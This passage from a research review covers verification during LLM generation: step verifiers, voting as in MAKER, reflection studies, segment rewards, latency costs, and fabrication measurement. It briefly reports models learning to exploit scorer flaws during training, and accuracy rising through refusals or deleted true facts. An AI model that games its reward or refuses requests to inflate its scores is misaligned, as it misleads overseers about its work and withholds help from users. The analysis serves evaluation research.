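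The verifier's scores tend to lie close to 0 or 1, which makes it hard to set a threshold for doubtful steps. It is also more likely to reject a step if it has rejected an earlier one. In a checking loop, one false alarm could therefore lead to several more, unless the system has the verifier judge only the newest step.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training a verifier without step labels, rewarding it only for judging the final answer correctly. The idea is that careful reasoning about the steps makes a correct verdict more likely, so the reward also improves the verifier's checking of steps. Khalifa and colleagues had less success with outcomes alone. When they selected critiques by whether the final verdict was right, the verifier was much worse, even with almost twice as many examples. However, they trained the verifier to imitate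 these critiques, while the newer method uses reinforcement learning.

### Guiding a search and gaming the scorer

Step scores can guide the writing as it happens. In a beam search, the system keeps several partial solutions, has the model propose several next steps for each, scores the results and continues only from the best. If it keeps four partial solutions and draws four continuations of each, it chooses the best four of 16 at each step. It can drop a bad step before later steps build on it, and it doesn't need a threshold because it only ranks the candidates.

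Khalifa and colleagues used this kind of search with Llama 3.2 3B on 100 problems from MATH-500. Accuracy was about 5 points higher with a 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM than with the conventional reward model of the same size. With 16 partial solutions, it was also more than 7 points higher than with the best publicly available reward model tested.

The same idea works for agents, where a step is an action such as running a command. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) chose each action from several candidates. As the number of candidates rose from one to nine, the success rate rose from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, which simulates customer service, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

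A wider search also makes the system more likely to select a wrong step that the scorer overrates. Suppose 1% of proposed steps contain an error that the scorer rates above every correct step. With one candidate, the system accepts such an error 1% of the time. This rises to 15% if it picks the best of 16 candidates (1 − 0.99^16), and to 47% with 64. Khalifa and colleagues found a similar effect on physics questions, where accuracy with the conventional reward model dropped substantially once there were 32 solutions to choose from.

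*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained against step scores can likewise learn to exploit flaws in the scorer without reasoning any better. But rewarding only the final answer gives a lucky guess as much reward as a sound argument. In *PRIME* (2026), a reward that required both sound reasoning and a right answer raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base to 41.7%, compared with 37.1% for a reward based on the answer alone.

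*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids learned scorers by having a program check each step against declared rules, such as the input and output types an operation must have. The check is exact but covers only what the rules express, so a step that must return a number can return the wrong one and still pass.

### Voting on every step

A system can also correct steps without a scorer, by asking for each step several times and comparing the answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that used this method to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER got all of them right using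 GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning.

MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The call receives the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. It does not receive the rest of the history, so the context does not grow.

For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. With k = 3, the votes A, A, B, A, A settle the matter, because A then leads by four to one. Let p be the chance that a single answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers agree with each other. The right answer then wins with probability

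1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

A task of s steps succeeds only if the right answer wins every time, so the chance of a flawless run is

(1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)^(−s)

Suppose p is 99.9%, close to the accuracy the researchers measured for ordinary responses. Without voting, the chance of getting more than a million moves right in a row is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate per step by about a thousand.

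Solving the formula for k gives the lead needed to reach a target probability t:

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) ÷ ln((1 − p) ÷ p), rounded up

For long tasks, t^(−1/s) − 1 is almost exactly −ln(t) ÷ s, so k grows with the logarithm of s. Making the task 1,000 times longer therefore adds a fixed amount to k before rounding. The next table applies the formula to a 95% chance of a flawless run.

| Accuracy of one answer (p) | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
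|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 99% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 60% | 25 | 42 | 59 |

This result depends on splitting the task finely. If one call produces m moves, two answers agree only if all m moves match, and the chance of a fully correct answer falls to p^m. For the same k, the computation needed for the whole task rises by a factor of about 1 ÷ p^(m − 1). With p = 99%, that factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per call and about 23,000 for 1,000 moves per call.

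The formulas assume that errors are independent, and the experiment showed that this was only roughly true. A few positions were much harder for the model than others for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced correlated errors by discarding any response that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, apparently because the reasoning in them had become confused. Discarding badly formatted responses, instead of repairing them, also left fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

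MAKER depends on each step having one right answer, and it counts votes as equal only if they match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. In a biography, ten samples of the next sentence could state ten different true facts, and none would get more votes than the others. The system could group answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but it would first have to turn each claim into a question with a single answer.

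Voting also fails when the most common answer is wrong, and more votes then make the error more likely. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer wins the vote in 23% of cases with k = 3 and 2% with k = 10.

The researchers are working on tasks that don't come with a ready-made plan. In a preliminary version, the model also splits the task into parts and votes on how to split it. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, another task with one right answer.

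### Re-examination inside the reasoning

Reasoning models can pause and check their work without an outer loop, often writing a phrase such as "Wait" before taking a second look. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found that rechecking a finished answer contributes little to the models' accuracy.

Researchers collected 3,427 reasoning traces on mathematics problems from each of eight models, including DeepSeek-R1. Another model marked every point where a trace reached a possible answer, and the researchers counted the text between each such answer and the next as a reflection. In over 90% of reflections, the model kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

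The models generated between 16.8% and 47.8% of their tokens after their first answer, but this reflection raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The gain still matters somewhat. If a model's first answer is right 70% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points means that reflection corrected a net 12% of its wrong answers. The models also allocated reflection poorly, doing more of it on easy problems than on hard ones.

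Reflections were more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues cut traces off at different points, from the first answer to the sixth, and trained two models on the resulting sets, which had the same number of tokens. Training on traces with six answers instead of one raised final accuracy by 4.05 points on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and better correction afterwards for 0.3. They suggest that the longer traces show several ways to solve the same problem.

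The study barely covers checks that a model makes before it has an answer, because its definition of reflection excludes them. If a model corrects a wrong sign halfway through a calculation, the correction counts towards the accuracy of the first answer. Other evidence suggests that such corrections are common. The reasoning model in *Athena* usually reached the right answer even from a wrong step, and Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models when he planted errors in their work. Checking steps as they are written may therefore help much more than reviewing the finished answer.

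Mathematics may also make reflection look more effective than it generally is, since a model can often test an answer by substituting it into the problem. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested models on an open-ended task to see whether a second attempt repeats the kind of failure in the first, and reports systematic failures in their reflective reasoning.

### Rewarding parts of a text during training

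Essays and reports have no single correct next step, but a judge can still score them part by part. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) used such scores in *Breaking the Long Horizon* to train models to write long reports. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward to a whole report, so a weak paragraph in a good report is rewarded as much as a strong one. Their method, short-horizon process supervision, rewards each segment separately.

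The model receives the request, a section title and the text so far, and writes eight versions of the next segment. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each version from 0 to 5 for adherence to the outline, coherence with the earlier text and relevance to the request. The reward r is the average of the three scores, and training compares it with the rewards of the other versions:

advantage = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation

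Suppose one version scores 4, 5 and 3, which gives a reward of 4. If the rewards for all eight versions average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, this version's advantage is +1, and training makes similar text more likely in that position. The comparison is fair because all eight versions continue from the same text.

The table shows overall scores out of 100 on DeepResearch Bench, a test of report writing. "Best of eight" means that the untrained model wrote eight reports and the judge picked one.

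| Model | Untrained | Best of eight | One reward per report | One score per segment | Three scores per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.49 | 34.80 | 33.42 | 34.55 | 35.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.85 | 35.92 | 36.03 | 36.48 | 38.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.09 | 26.85 | 27.60 | 29.55 | 31.16 |

The full method raised Qwen3-32B's score from 35.85 to 38.84, while a single reward per report barely changed it. Most of this gain came from dividing the judgement into three criteria. Rewarding each segment with a single overall score added only 0.45 points over rewarding whole reports, and using three criteria added another 2.36. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B scored 34.16 when the three-part scores were added up and applied to the whole report, and 35.61 when each segment received its own reward. Both the separate criteria and the segment-level rewards therefore seem to help.

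Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the rewards and graded the results. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that using the same family of judges for both makes a test circular. Xu and colleagues repeated the grading with a Qwen model, which put the methods in the same order. Human readers agreed, and their average ranks out of three were 1.84 for the full method, 2.41 for whole-report rewards and 2.72 for the untrained model.

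None of the three criteria is factual accuracy. A paragraph about an award that a writer never won could get full marks if it suited its heading, followed smoothly from the previous paragraph and addressed the request. The grades on DeepResearch Bench measured completeness, insight, instruction following and readability, so the results show less drift in relevance and coherence, but not whether the amount of fabrication changed.

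A judge can score a segment for factual accuracy if it has a source to compare the text with. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) treats each entry in a doctor's note as a step. One entry in a generated note prescribed ibuprofen, an ice pack, a heat wrap and a neck brace, some of which were invented. The paper's reward model scored the entry 0.0067 out of 1.

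It is less clear that models should be rewarded for true claims in their reasoning as well as in their answers. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared rewards based on checking every claim in the chain of reasoning, checking only the final answer, or checking a summary of the reasoning that the model wrote afterwards. Checking the whole chain improved answers based on a supplied document but made answers on LongFact worse. The researchers concluded that its gains on long-form tasks were negligible for the large amount of computation it required.

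They suspect that the judge mistook tentative ideas for final claims. When the reasoning model in the CheckRLM example guessed that a film was from the 1980s, it could still have revised that guess. A reward that punishes every such guess discourages the model from considering possibilities that it might later reject.

Checking the summary gave mixed results. On biographies by Qwen3-4B, the share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 52.2% when the reward covered only the answer and to 75.7% when it covered the summary. For MiMo-7B, an open model from Xiaomi, the share was lower when the reward covered the summary (27.2%) than when it covered only the answer (32.7%).

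Both rewards also made the texts shorter, partly because an answer earned credit for accuracy only if every claim in it was supported. With the answer-only reward, the average number of claims in Qwen3-4B's biographies fell from 16.6 to 5.2. False claims fell from about 11.8 to 2.5, but true ones also fell, from about 4.8 to 2.7. With the summary reward, true claims rose to about 6.1 and false ones fell to 1.9. When the researchers added a reward for making more claims, the texts became longer again and less accurate.

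## What checking costs in time and computation

Checking affects total computation, total time and latency. Total computation is the work the processors do, measured in arithmetic operations, tokens or seconds of processor time. Total time is how long the system takes to finish the text. Latency is how long a user waits for output, and users notice it most before the first text appears. A change can improve one without improving the others. If a checker has five questions to answer and each takes two seconds, answering them all at once instead of one after another cuts the check from ten seconds to two, but the computation stays the same.

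### A formula for total time

Suppose a model writes L tokens at v tokens per second, in chunks of c tokens. The system checks a share q of the chunks, each check takes t seconds, and the system redrafts a share d of the checked chunks once, without checking them again. The total time is

T = L ÷ v + (L ÷ c) × q × (t + d × c ÷ v)

The first term is the time needed to write the text. The second is the number of checked chunks multiplied by the average time each chunk adds.

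Generating 2,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second takes 40 seconds. If the system spends two seconds checking each 50-token chunk and redrafts a fifth of them, the checks add 80 seconds and the redrafts add 8, for a total of 128 seconds. Checking the redrafts too would add 16 seconds. If the system checks only a quarter of the chunks, redrafts a fifth of those and doesn't check the redrafts, the total is 62 seconds.

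The first chunk takes one second to write and two to check, so the first text appears after three seconds if it passes. After that, a new chunk arrives every 3.2 seconds on average. A chunk of fifty tokens is about 37 words, which take about nine seconds to read at 250 words per minute. A reader would rarely wait after the first chunk, even though the whole text takes more than three times as long to finish as it would without checking. A program that needs the complete text has to wait 128 seconds.

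Larger chunks require fewer checks but delay the first text, which appears after six seconds at the earliest with 200-token chunks. If each 50-token piece has an independent 20% chance of failing, a 200-token chunk fails 59% of the time. The total time is then 84 seconds if a check still takes two seconds, or 144 seconds if it takes four times as long because the chunk contains four times as many claims.

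### Measured costs

The time and computation a check takes depend mostly on how much extra text the system has to generate. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) lists the extra work for several methods. Using token probabilities adds almost none, and asking the model to judge its own answer takes one more generation. Drawing m extra samples takes m generations plus at least m comparisons of meaning. Comparing every pair of responses, as semantic entropy may require, takes m(m + 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, or 55 for ten extra samples.

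The number of generated tokens grows quickly when a system checks every claim. Suppose a 25-token sentence has four claims, and the detector in SHARS asks two questions about each claim and samples ten answers of ten tokens to each question. The detector then generates 800 tokens of answers to check that one sentence.

At the other extreme, a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B needs one multiplication for each of the 8,192 numbers in a hidden state, while the model itself needs about 70 billion multiplications per token. Obeso and colleagues call the extra computation negligible.

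Few studies measure the time or computation that checking takes in the same way. Spataru and colleagues estimated the number of arithmetic operations, Guo and colleagues timed each token, and Kang and colleagues timed whole biographies written by GPT-3.5. In *FastDC*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed a system that checks complete answers, with and without a set of shortcuts. In the table, RARR is an earlier method that searches for evidence about a finished draft and then revises it.

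| Method | Measured by | Cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the end token is in the top 5 | Spataru and colleagues | About half the operations | Unchecked writing |
| Stop when inconsistency rises by 30% | Spataru and colleagues | About 6 times the operations | Unchecked writing |
| Stop when inconsistency rises by 70% | Spataru and colleagues | About 9 times the operations | Unchecked writing |
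| Best of five versions of each sentence | Spataru and colleagues | About 40 times the operations | Unchecked writing |
| Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding, no rollbacks | Guo and colleagues | 5–7% more time per token | Unchecked writing |
| Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding, ten rollbacks | Guo and colleagues | 19–21% more time per token | Unchecked writing |
| Self-Refine | Guo and colleagues | 425–441% more time per token | Unchecked writing |
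| Once-More, on AIME | Gao and colleagues | 17–21% fewer tokens | Self-Refine |
| EVER, self-check | Kang and colleagues | 196 seconds per biography | RARR, 211 seconds |
| EVER, check with evidence | Kang and colleagues | 142 seconds per biography | RARR, 211 seconds |
| EVER, retrieval before writing and check with evidence | Kang and colleagues | 115 seconds per biography | RARR, 211 seconds |
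| FastDC, one-sentence answers | Li and colleagues | 7.5 seconds per answer | Same checks without shortcuts, 11.4 seconds |
| FastDC, one-paragraph answers | Li and colleagues | 38.0 seconds per answer | Same checks without shortcuts, 46.6 seconds |

Only the first seven rows compare checking with not checking. Once-More's saving is relative to Self-Refine, which itself uses a lot of computation because it rewrites whole drafts. Kang and colleagues give no time for unchecked biographies, so their figures show only that EVER was faster than RARR. On HotpotQA, EVER with evidence took 87 seconds per question, while CRITIC, which checks and revises a finished answer up to three times, took 84. Checking during generation was therefore not consistently slower than checking afterwards.

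EVER was faster on biographies when it searched for evidence than when it relied on the model to check itself, but slower on HotpotQA, where the self-check took 74 seconds per question. The version that also searched before writing was the fastest on both, perhaps because its drafts contained fewer errors to repair.

Ending a text when the end token becomes likely saves computation, because the model writes less and needs no extra samples. But stopping when the text is inconsistent with three other biographies, which the model must also generate, takes several times as much computation as writing the whole text. Choosing the best of five versions, which takes the most computation of any method in the table, raised precision by less than nine percentage points.

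### Checking fewer chunks

The most direct way to save time and computation is to send fewer chunks to the checker. Gao and colleagues tested this by varying Once-More's trigger threshold. The table gives results for the version that uses only the probability of the most likely token.

| Share of chunks checked | AIME 2024, run time | AIME 2024, accuracy | GPQA, run time | GPQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
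| 12.5% | 1,693 s | 36.6% | 1,987 s | 51.0% |
| 25% | 3,579 s | 36.6% | 3,640 s | 54.5% |
| 50% | 6,448 s | 36.6% | 4,953 s | 61.6% |

On AIME, checking four times as many chunks made the run take almost four times as long. The formula above implies that checks and redrafts took up nearly all of the run time. With the default trigger, which uses five candidate tokens, the run time rose only 2.5-fold.

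Gao and colleagues conclude that the threshold mainly affects run time, not accuracy. That fits the AIME results but not the GPQA results, where accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points. With the default trigger, it rose from 47.5% to 55.0%. A system that checks very few chunks may therefore save time but miss errors it could have corrected.

Another way to save computation is to look ahead only when the next token is uncertain. In *HALLUCANA*, Li, Dayanik and colleagues (2024) have the model try three continuations of up to eight tokens each at these points. A probe at the end of each continuation rules out those that look false. In "King Charles was born in the Buckingham Palace", the system might look ahead at "Buckingham" but not at "Palace", which follows almost automatically.

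Looking ahead at every token would require up to 24 trial tokens for each token of text. If only one token in ten is uncertain enough to trigger a lookahead, the average falls to at most 2.4. HALLUCANA can also decline a request before writing anything if another probe predicts from the request alone that the answer will be poor. The paper reports that the method used less than a sixth of the computation of the methods it was compared with, though declined requests may account for part of that reduction.

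Sampling can also stop early, once the remaining samples can no longer change the decision. FastDC scores the first answer by multiplying its average uncertainty per token by its average distance in meaning from ten sampled answers, and sends it for correction if the score exceeds a threshold. The distance is at most 2, so an answer with an uncertainty of 0.04 cannot score above 0.08. If the threshold is 0.083, the system can accept that answer without waiting for any samples.

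When several checks are necessary, they can run in parallel. EVER validates all the concepts in a sentence at once. The implementation notes for Once-More suggest either running separate checks of facts, format and safety in parallel or starting with those that need the least computation. Parallel checks give a faster verdict, but the second approach saves computation whenever an early check rejects the chunk, because the remaining checks can be skipped.

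### Reusing stored computation

A model can cache intermediate results for each token it processes, so it needs to process only the new tokens when the text continues. This saves computation during checking because each new chunk usually has to be read together with everything before it. In the 2,000-token example, a checker that starts from the beginning for each of the 40 chunks processes 50 + 100 + … + 2,000 = 41,000 tokens. A checker that keeps its cache processes each of the 2,000 tokens once, plus its questions and verdicts.

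The cache also means that rollback takes little computation. When Once-More rejects a chunk, it trims the writing model's cache back to the restore point, so the model does not have to reprocess the accepted text. A separate checking model still has to process the text, because one model cannot normally use another's cache.

*Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation* (2026) saves computation in a similar way. A small model writes a draft, and a larger one checks whether it is correct up to each of several points. The method adds a short request for a verdict at every point and processes everything in one pass, because checking each point separately could take more time than the small model saves. If each request takes ten tokens, checking the 2,000-token text at 40 points means processing 2,400 tokens. However, the draft has to exist before the pass starts, so the method suits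 checking chunks in batches better than checking after each one.

Corrections can also take less time, because they often leave most of the wording unchanged. For example, if a draft contains the phrase "first opened in 1997 and is located in central Rome" about a museum that the evidence shows opened in 1998, only the year has to change. FastDC uses the old wording as a prediction of the correcting model's next tokens. The model can confirm several predicted tokens in one step, and it generates its own token only where the prediction is wrong. In paragraph-length answers, 38% of the corrected text matched predictions taken from the old answer.

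Checking several tokens at once can speed up a single check but slow down a busy service. For paragraph-length answers, it reduced the number of answers completed per second by 16% because it slowed down other requests on the same processor. The number rose by 36% after Li and colleagues separated the checking from the work for other requests during the attention step.

FastDC's other main shortcut is to compute the opening only once when several samples begin with the same words. This avoided 29% of the token computations for one-sentence answers but only 7% for paragraphs, where the samples soon diverge.

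### Writing on while a check runs

In the basic loop, the writer stops after each chunk until the checker has finished. An asynchronous system lets the writer continue during the check and discards the new text if the earlier chunk fails.

In the example, a chunk takes one second to write and two to check. Suppose there are enough processors to check several chunks at once. If every chunk passes, the text takes 42 seconds, with 40 for writing and two for the last check. Each failure adds about three seconds, two for writing text that the system discards and one for the redraft. With eight failures, the total is about 66 seconds, compared with 128 when the model waits for each check. Saving this time takes more computation, because the model writes 64 chunks' worth of text instead of 48.

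*Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* (2025) checks steps during generation to make reasoning faster, not more accurate. A small model drafts several future steps while a large model writes its own versions of them in parallel. A verifier decides whether each draft is an acceptable substitute for the large model's version. If it rejects one, the system uses the large model's version and starts drafting again from there. The paper's analysis of the possible speed-up treats the verifier's time as negligible, which would be unrealistic for a fact-checker that has to search the web.

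FastDC reports measurements of overlapping fact checks. It runs up to two checks at once and records which version of the answer each one used. If the first check leads to a correction, the system discards the second check's result and repeats that check on the corrected version, even if the two checks concern different facts. The outcome is therefore the same as if the checks had run one after another.

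Overlapping the checks raised the number of completed answers per second by only 3.8% for one-sentence answers and 2.2% for paragraphs. One likely reason is that a single processor was already handling up to 32 questions at a time, so it had little spare capacity. An asynchronous system should gain more when processors would otherwise be idle, such as when the writer is waiting for search results.

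### Showing text before or after it passes

A system can hold text back until it passes its checks, or show it immediately and correct it later. FastDC checks complete answers and returns nothing until all checks are finished, so users wait longer. Even with its shortcuts, they waited an average of 38 seconds for a paragraph, and more than about 72 seconds in 5% of cases. Checking in chunks lets a system show text sooner. *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (2025) describes a system that verifies each sentence, and rewrites it if necessary, before adding it to the answer. A service could show each sentence as soon as it is added.

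A system that never deletes more than a few words can avoid retracting text by holding back only that many. Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding goes back ten tokens when it detects an error. At the speed Guo and colleagues measured for an 8-billion-parameter model, a ten-token buffer would delay the text by about a third of a second, plus the time for any repairs. Once-More can go back past chunks it has already accepted, so it would need a buffer of several chunks.

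Showing text immediately removes the initial wait, but the reader may believe, copy or act on a false statement before the system deletes it. A warning is less disruptive than a deletion. The probes by Obeso and colleagues score each token as the model writes it, and their paper illustrates this with a legal text in which the more suspect words are highlighted more strongly. The reader gets the text without delay but has to decide what to do about the highlighted parts.

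A service can also decide whether to show text before checking it based on the content. For example, it can show ordinary sentences at once and hold back those that contain medical doses or legal citations until they pass the check. Text that triggers an action needs to pass before the action is taken, because deleting a command from the screen does not undo its effects.

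## Does checking during generation reduce fabrication?

Checking during generation justifies its extra time and computation only if the finished text contains fewer fabrications and keeps most of its true statements. Many of the methods described so far raised factual precision. But a system that checks each chunk usually also adds outside evidence, a second model, extra drafts or a chance to stop early, and any of these could raise precision without checks between chunks.

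### Checking before or after the next chunk

The closest comparison between checking during generation and checking afterwards, with no outside evidence in either case, uses biographies written by Llama 65B. Kang and colleagues report a FActScore of 55.9% for unchecked drafts, 71.4% with Chain-of-Verification on complete drafts, and 72.9% with EVER's self-check of each sentence during generation. Checking the finished draft gained 15.5 points, and checking sentence by sentence gained only 1.5 more.

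Even that small difference may not be due to timing. Kang and colleagues copied the other two figures from Dhuliawala and colleagues, so the methods were tested in separate experiments with different prompts. If both scores are based on 183 biographies with about 12 facts each, their difference has a standard error of at least 1.3 points. Kang and colleagues also do not report how many facts EVER's biographies contained, so EVER may simply have left more out.

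With a search engine, the gap was much larger. RARR, which corrects finished drafts, raised Llama 2 7B's score from 36.8% to 37.8%, while EVER raised it to 76.9%. However, RARR makes the smallest edits it can, whereas EVER rewrites whole sentences that lack evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

*Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* describes a better-controlled test, which used the same checker (a fine-tuned Mistral 7B) and the same repairer (GPT-4o) in two arrangements. GPT-4o either rewrote only the faulty sentences, in order, or rewrote the whole answer if any sentence was faulty. The table shows results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, when the models had no supporting documents. The score measures how well another model can find the correct answers in the text.

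| Writer | No repair | Whole answer repaired | Sentences repaired in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.7 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 34.8 | 29.6 | 29.4 |

Repairing sentences in order was no more accurate, but on ASQA it reduced the text GPT-4o had to generate by about 40%. In a timing test with a smaller repair model, it took 3.07 seconds per answer instead of 5.98.

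Each model wrote its complete answer before the researchers cut it into sentences, so no model continued from a corrected sentence. The test therefore could not detect the main advantage expected of early checking, which is preventing one error from leading to others. The paper argues that early correction matters because in about 38% of the incorrect answers, every sentence from the first error onwards was false. But this figure includes answers in which only the last sentence was false, so it overstates how often one error led to another.

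CheckRLM let the model continue from corrected text. With this method, checking during reasoning beat checking afterwards by 13 points on one set of questions, but by less than two points on two others.

Early checks may also work better because later text can make an error harder to recognise. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied this with four agents working in sequence. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report of 300 to 500 words, and the fourth edited it. The researchers planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output. In one example, the first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second calculates a growth rate from the wrong figure, and the third attributes the growth to supply chain problems.

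A program that compared the numbers with correct reference figures detected 91.9% of the planted errors in the first agent's output but only 67.1% in the final report. GPT-4o judged the text without sources, and its detection rate fell from 72.0% to 50.9%. The rates may have fallen partly because later agents left out some of the wrong numbers.

In a separate test, 60.7% of the errors survived without any checks, 58.4% with one check at the end, and 16.2% with a check after every agent. This comparison is biased against the late check, because the system could not correct errors it found at the end. The researchers had also planted every error just before the first check, which caught 75.4% of them, while all the checks together caught 76.9%.

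*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) reports a large gain from checking the individual steps of a web-search agent. On 295 hard questions, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 58.5%, and the average number of steps fell from 1,185 to 211. However, the researchers chose questions that the unchecked agent often failed, which tends to exaggerate the improvement. They also scored the final answers, not the statements leading to them.

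*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared models that cite sources while writing with models that add or verify citations after drafting. There was a trade-off between how much of the text had citations and how many of the citations were correct. Retrieval had the largest effect on quality in both approaches, and it mattered more than when the citations were added.

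### More accurate or only shorter

A text can become more precise without becoming more useful. Suppose a biography makes 40 factual statements, and 18 of the first 20 are true but only ten of the last 20. Its precision is 28 ÷ 40 = 70%. Deleting the second half raises precision to 90%, but the reader loses ten true statements. If a checker instead removes eight of the 12 false statements and two of the true ones, precision rises to 87%. Judged by precision alone, deletion is better, although it leaves 18 true statements and the checker leaves 26.

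Refusals can have the same effect. Suppose a model's biographies of five famous people are 90% accurate and those of five obscure people are 30% accurate, for an average of 60%. If the model declines the obscure requests and the measure ignores refusals, the average rises to 90% even though none of the remaining biographies has improved. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that corrections and refusals can both raise measured accuracy, but under different denominators.

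Some measures count a refusal as a success. Wang and colleagues classified a long answer as correct if it contained no false claims, including when it made no claims at all. On biography requests, their training raised Qwen3-4B's share of correct responses from 5.0% to 44.2%, but the trained model also refused about 30% of the requests. If all those refusals were counted as correct, only about 14% of requests received a biography without errors.

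Tests on long answers show how many true facts a method can lose. *Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of combining repeated samples into one response. The table gives results for Llama 3 on LongFact. The fact counts are approximate because they come from the average scores.

| Method | Precision | True facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing | 90.0% | 90 | 10 |
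| Self-Refine with several samples | 89.4% | 59 | 7 |
| FSC, an earlier method for combining samples | 92.5% | 61 | 5 |
| Integrative decoding | 92.2% | 99 | 8 |

FSC had the highest precision, but it removed about 30 true facts and only five false ones. Integrative decoding had almost the same precision and increased the number of true facts. SHARS also increased the number of supported facts, although it refused more requests.

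Research reports can lose relevant sources in the same way. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026), a small model wrote briefs with citations on 63 research questions. A second system then deleted unsupported claims, rewrote them or changed their citations. These repairs raised the share of cited claims supported by their sources from 44% to 66–69%, but the share of relevant papers cited fell from 39% to 27–30%. The product of the two shares, which Chaganti calls trustworthy coverage, rose only from 0.168 to 0.184–0.197.

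Checks during generation can also leave gaps. Singh and Pawar found that in a third of the cases where a check caught an error, the wrong number disappeared but the next agent did not insert the correct one.

### Graders that make the same mistakes as the checker

Most of these studies use language models to count false statements, and those graders make mistakes. Mistakes unrelated to the checker's mainly make the comparison less precise, but if the grader and the checker make the same mistakes, the checked text appears more accurate than it is.

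Suppose a text has 100 statements, 30 of them false, and the checker removes 20 of the false ones. Precision rises from 70% to 87.5%. A grader that uses the same model and source as the checker may miss the same ten false statements the checker missed. It would then measure a rise from 80% to 100%. An independent grader that also catches two thirds of false statements would measure a rise from 80% to about 92%.

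EVER's results could have this problem because its Google searches can return the Wikipedia pages that the grader uses. The grader also relies on ChatGPT, which is closely related to the GPT-3.5 model that wrote and checked some of the biographies.

*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) tests a loop that checks and revises clinical notes. Its main measure is the share of notes the checker accepts. Revision raised this share from 26.8% to 83.2% for a small model and from 74.8% to 98.4% for a frontier model. A loop that keeps revising until its checker accepts the note will tend to raise this share even if the checker is often wrong. The small model's notes also improved on other measures, with critical fabrications falling from 26 to six across 250 patient visits and the notes becoming more complete.

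Graders with no connection to the checker can also be too generous. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic graders with human annotations of 400 long answers. Its score combines precision with the number of supported claims.

| Grader | Score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.792 | – |
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 22,848 |
| FActScore's method with Google search | 0.919 | 7,893 |
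| SAFE | 0.960 | 49,622 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 4,480 |

Every grader except FaStfact overestimated factual quality by more than ten points. The comparison may favour FaStfact, because the annotators appear to have worked by correcting its lists of claims. On biographies, which are the most common test of checking during generation, even FaStfact gave a score of 0.677 when the human score was 0.522.

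Several graders make errors partly because they rely on search snippets of 20 to 40 tokens, which often leave out the necessary evidence. Splitting the text into claims also causes errors. When Wan and colleagues inspected the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one answer, they found problems with 39. Some repeated other claims, while others were opinions or too vague to verify.

Chaganti took more care to keep the grader independent, grading the briefs with a model from a different family from the one that guided the repairs. A second independent grader, used to verify the study's main results, agreed with the first on 74.9% of claims, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The overall share of claims graded as supported was almost the same for both, at 51% and 52%. Averages over many claims may therefore be fairly stable even when verdicts on single claims are not.

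### Other ways to use the computation

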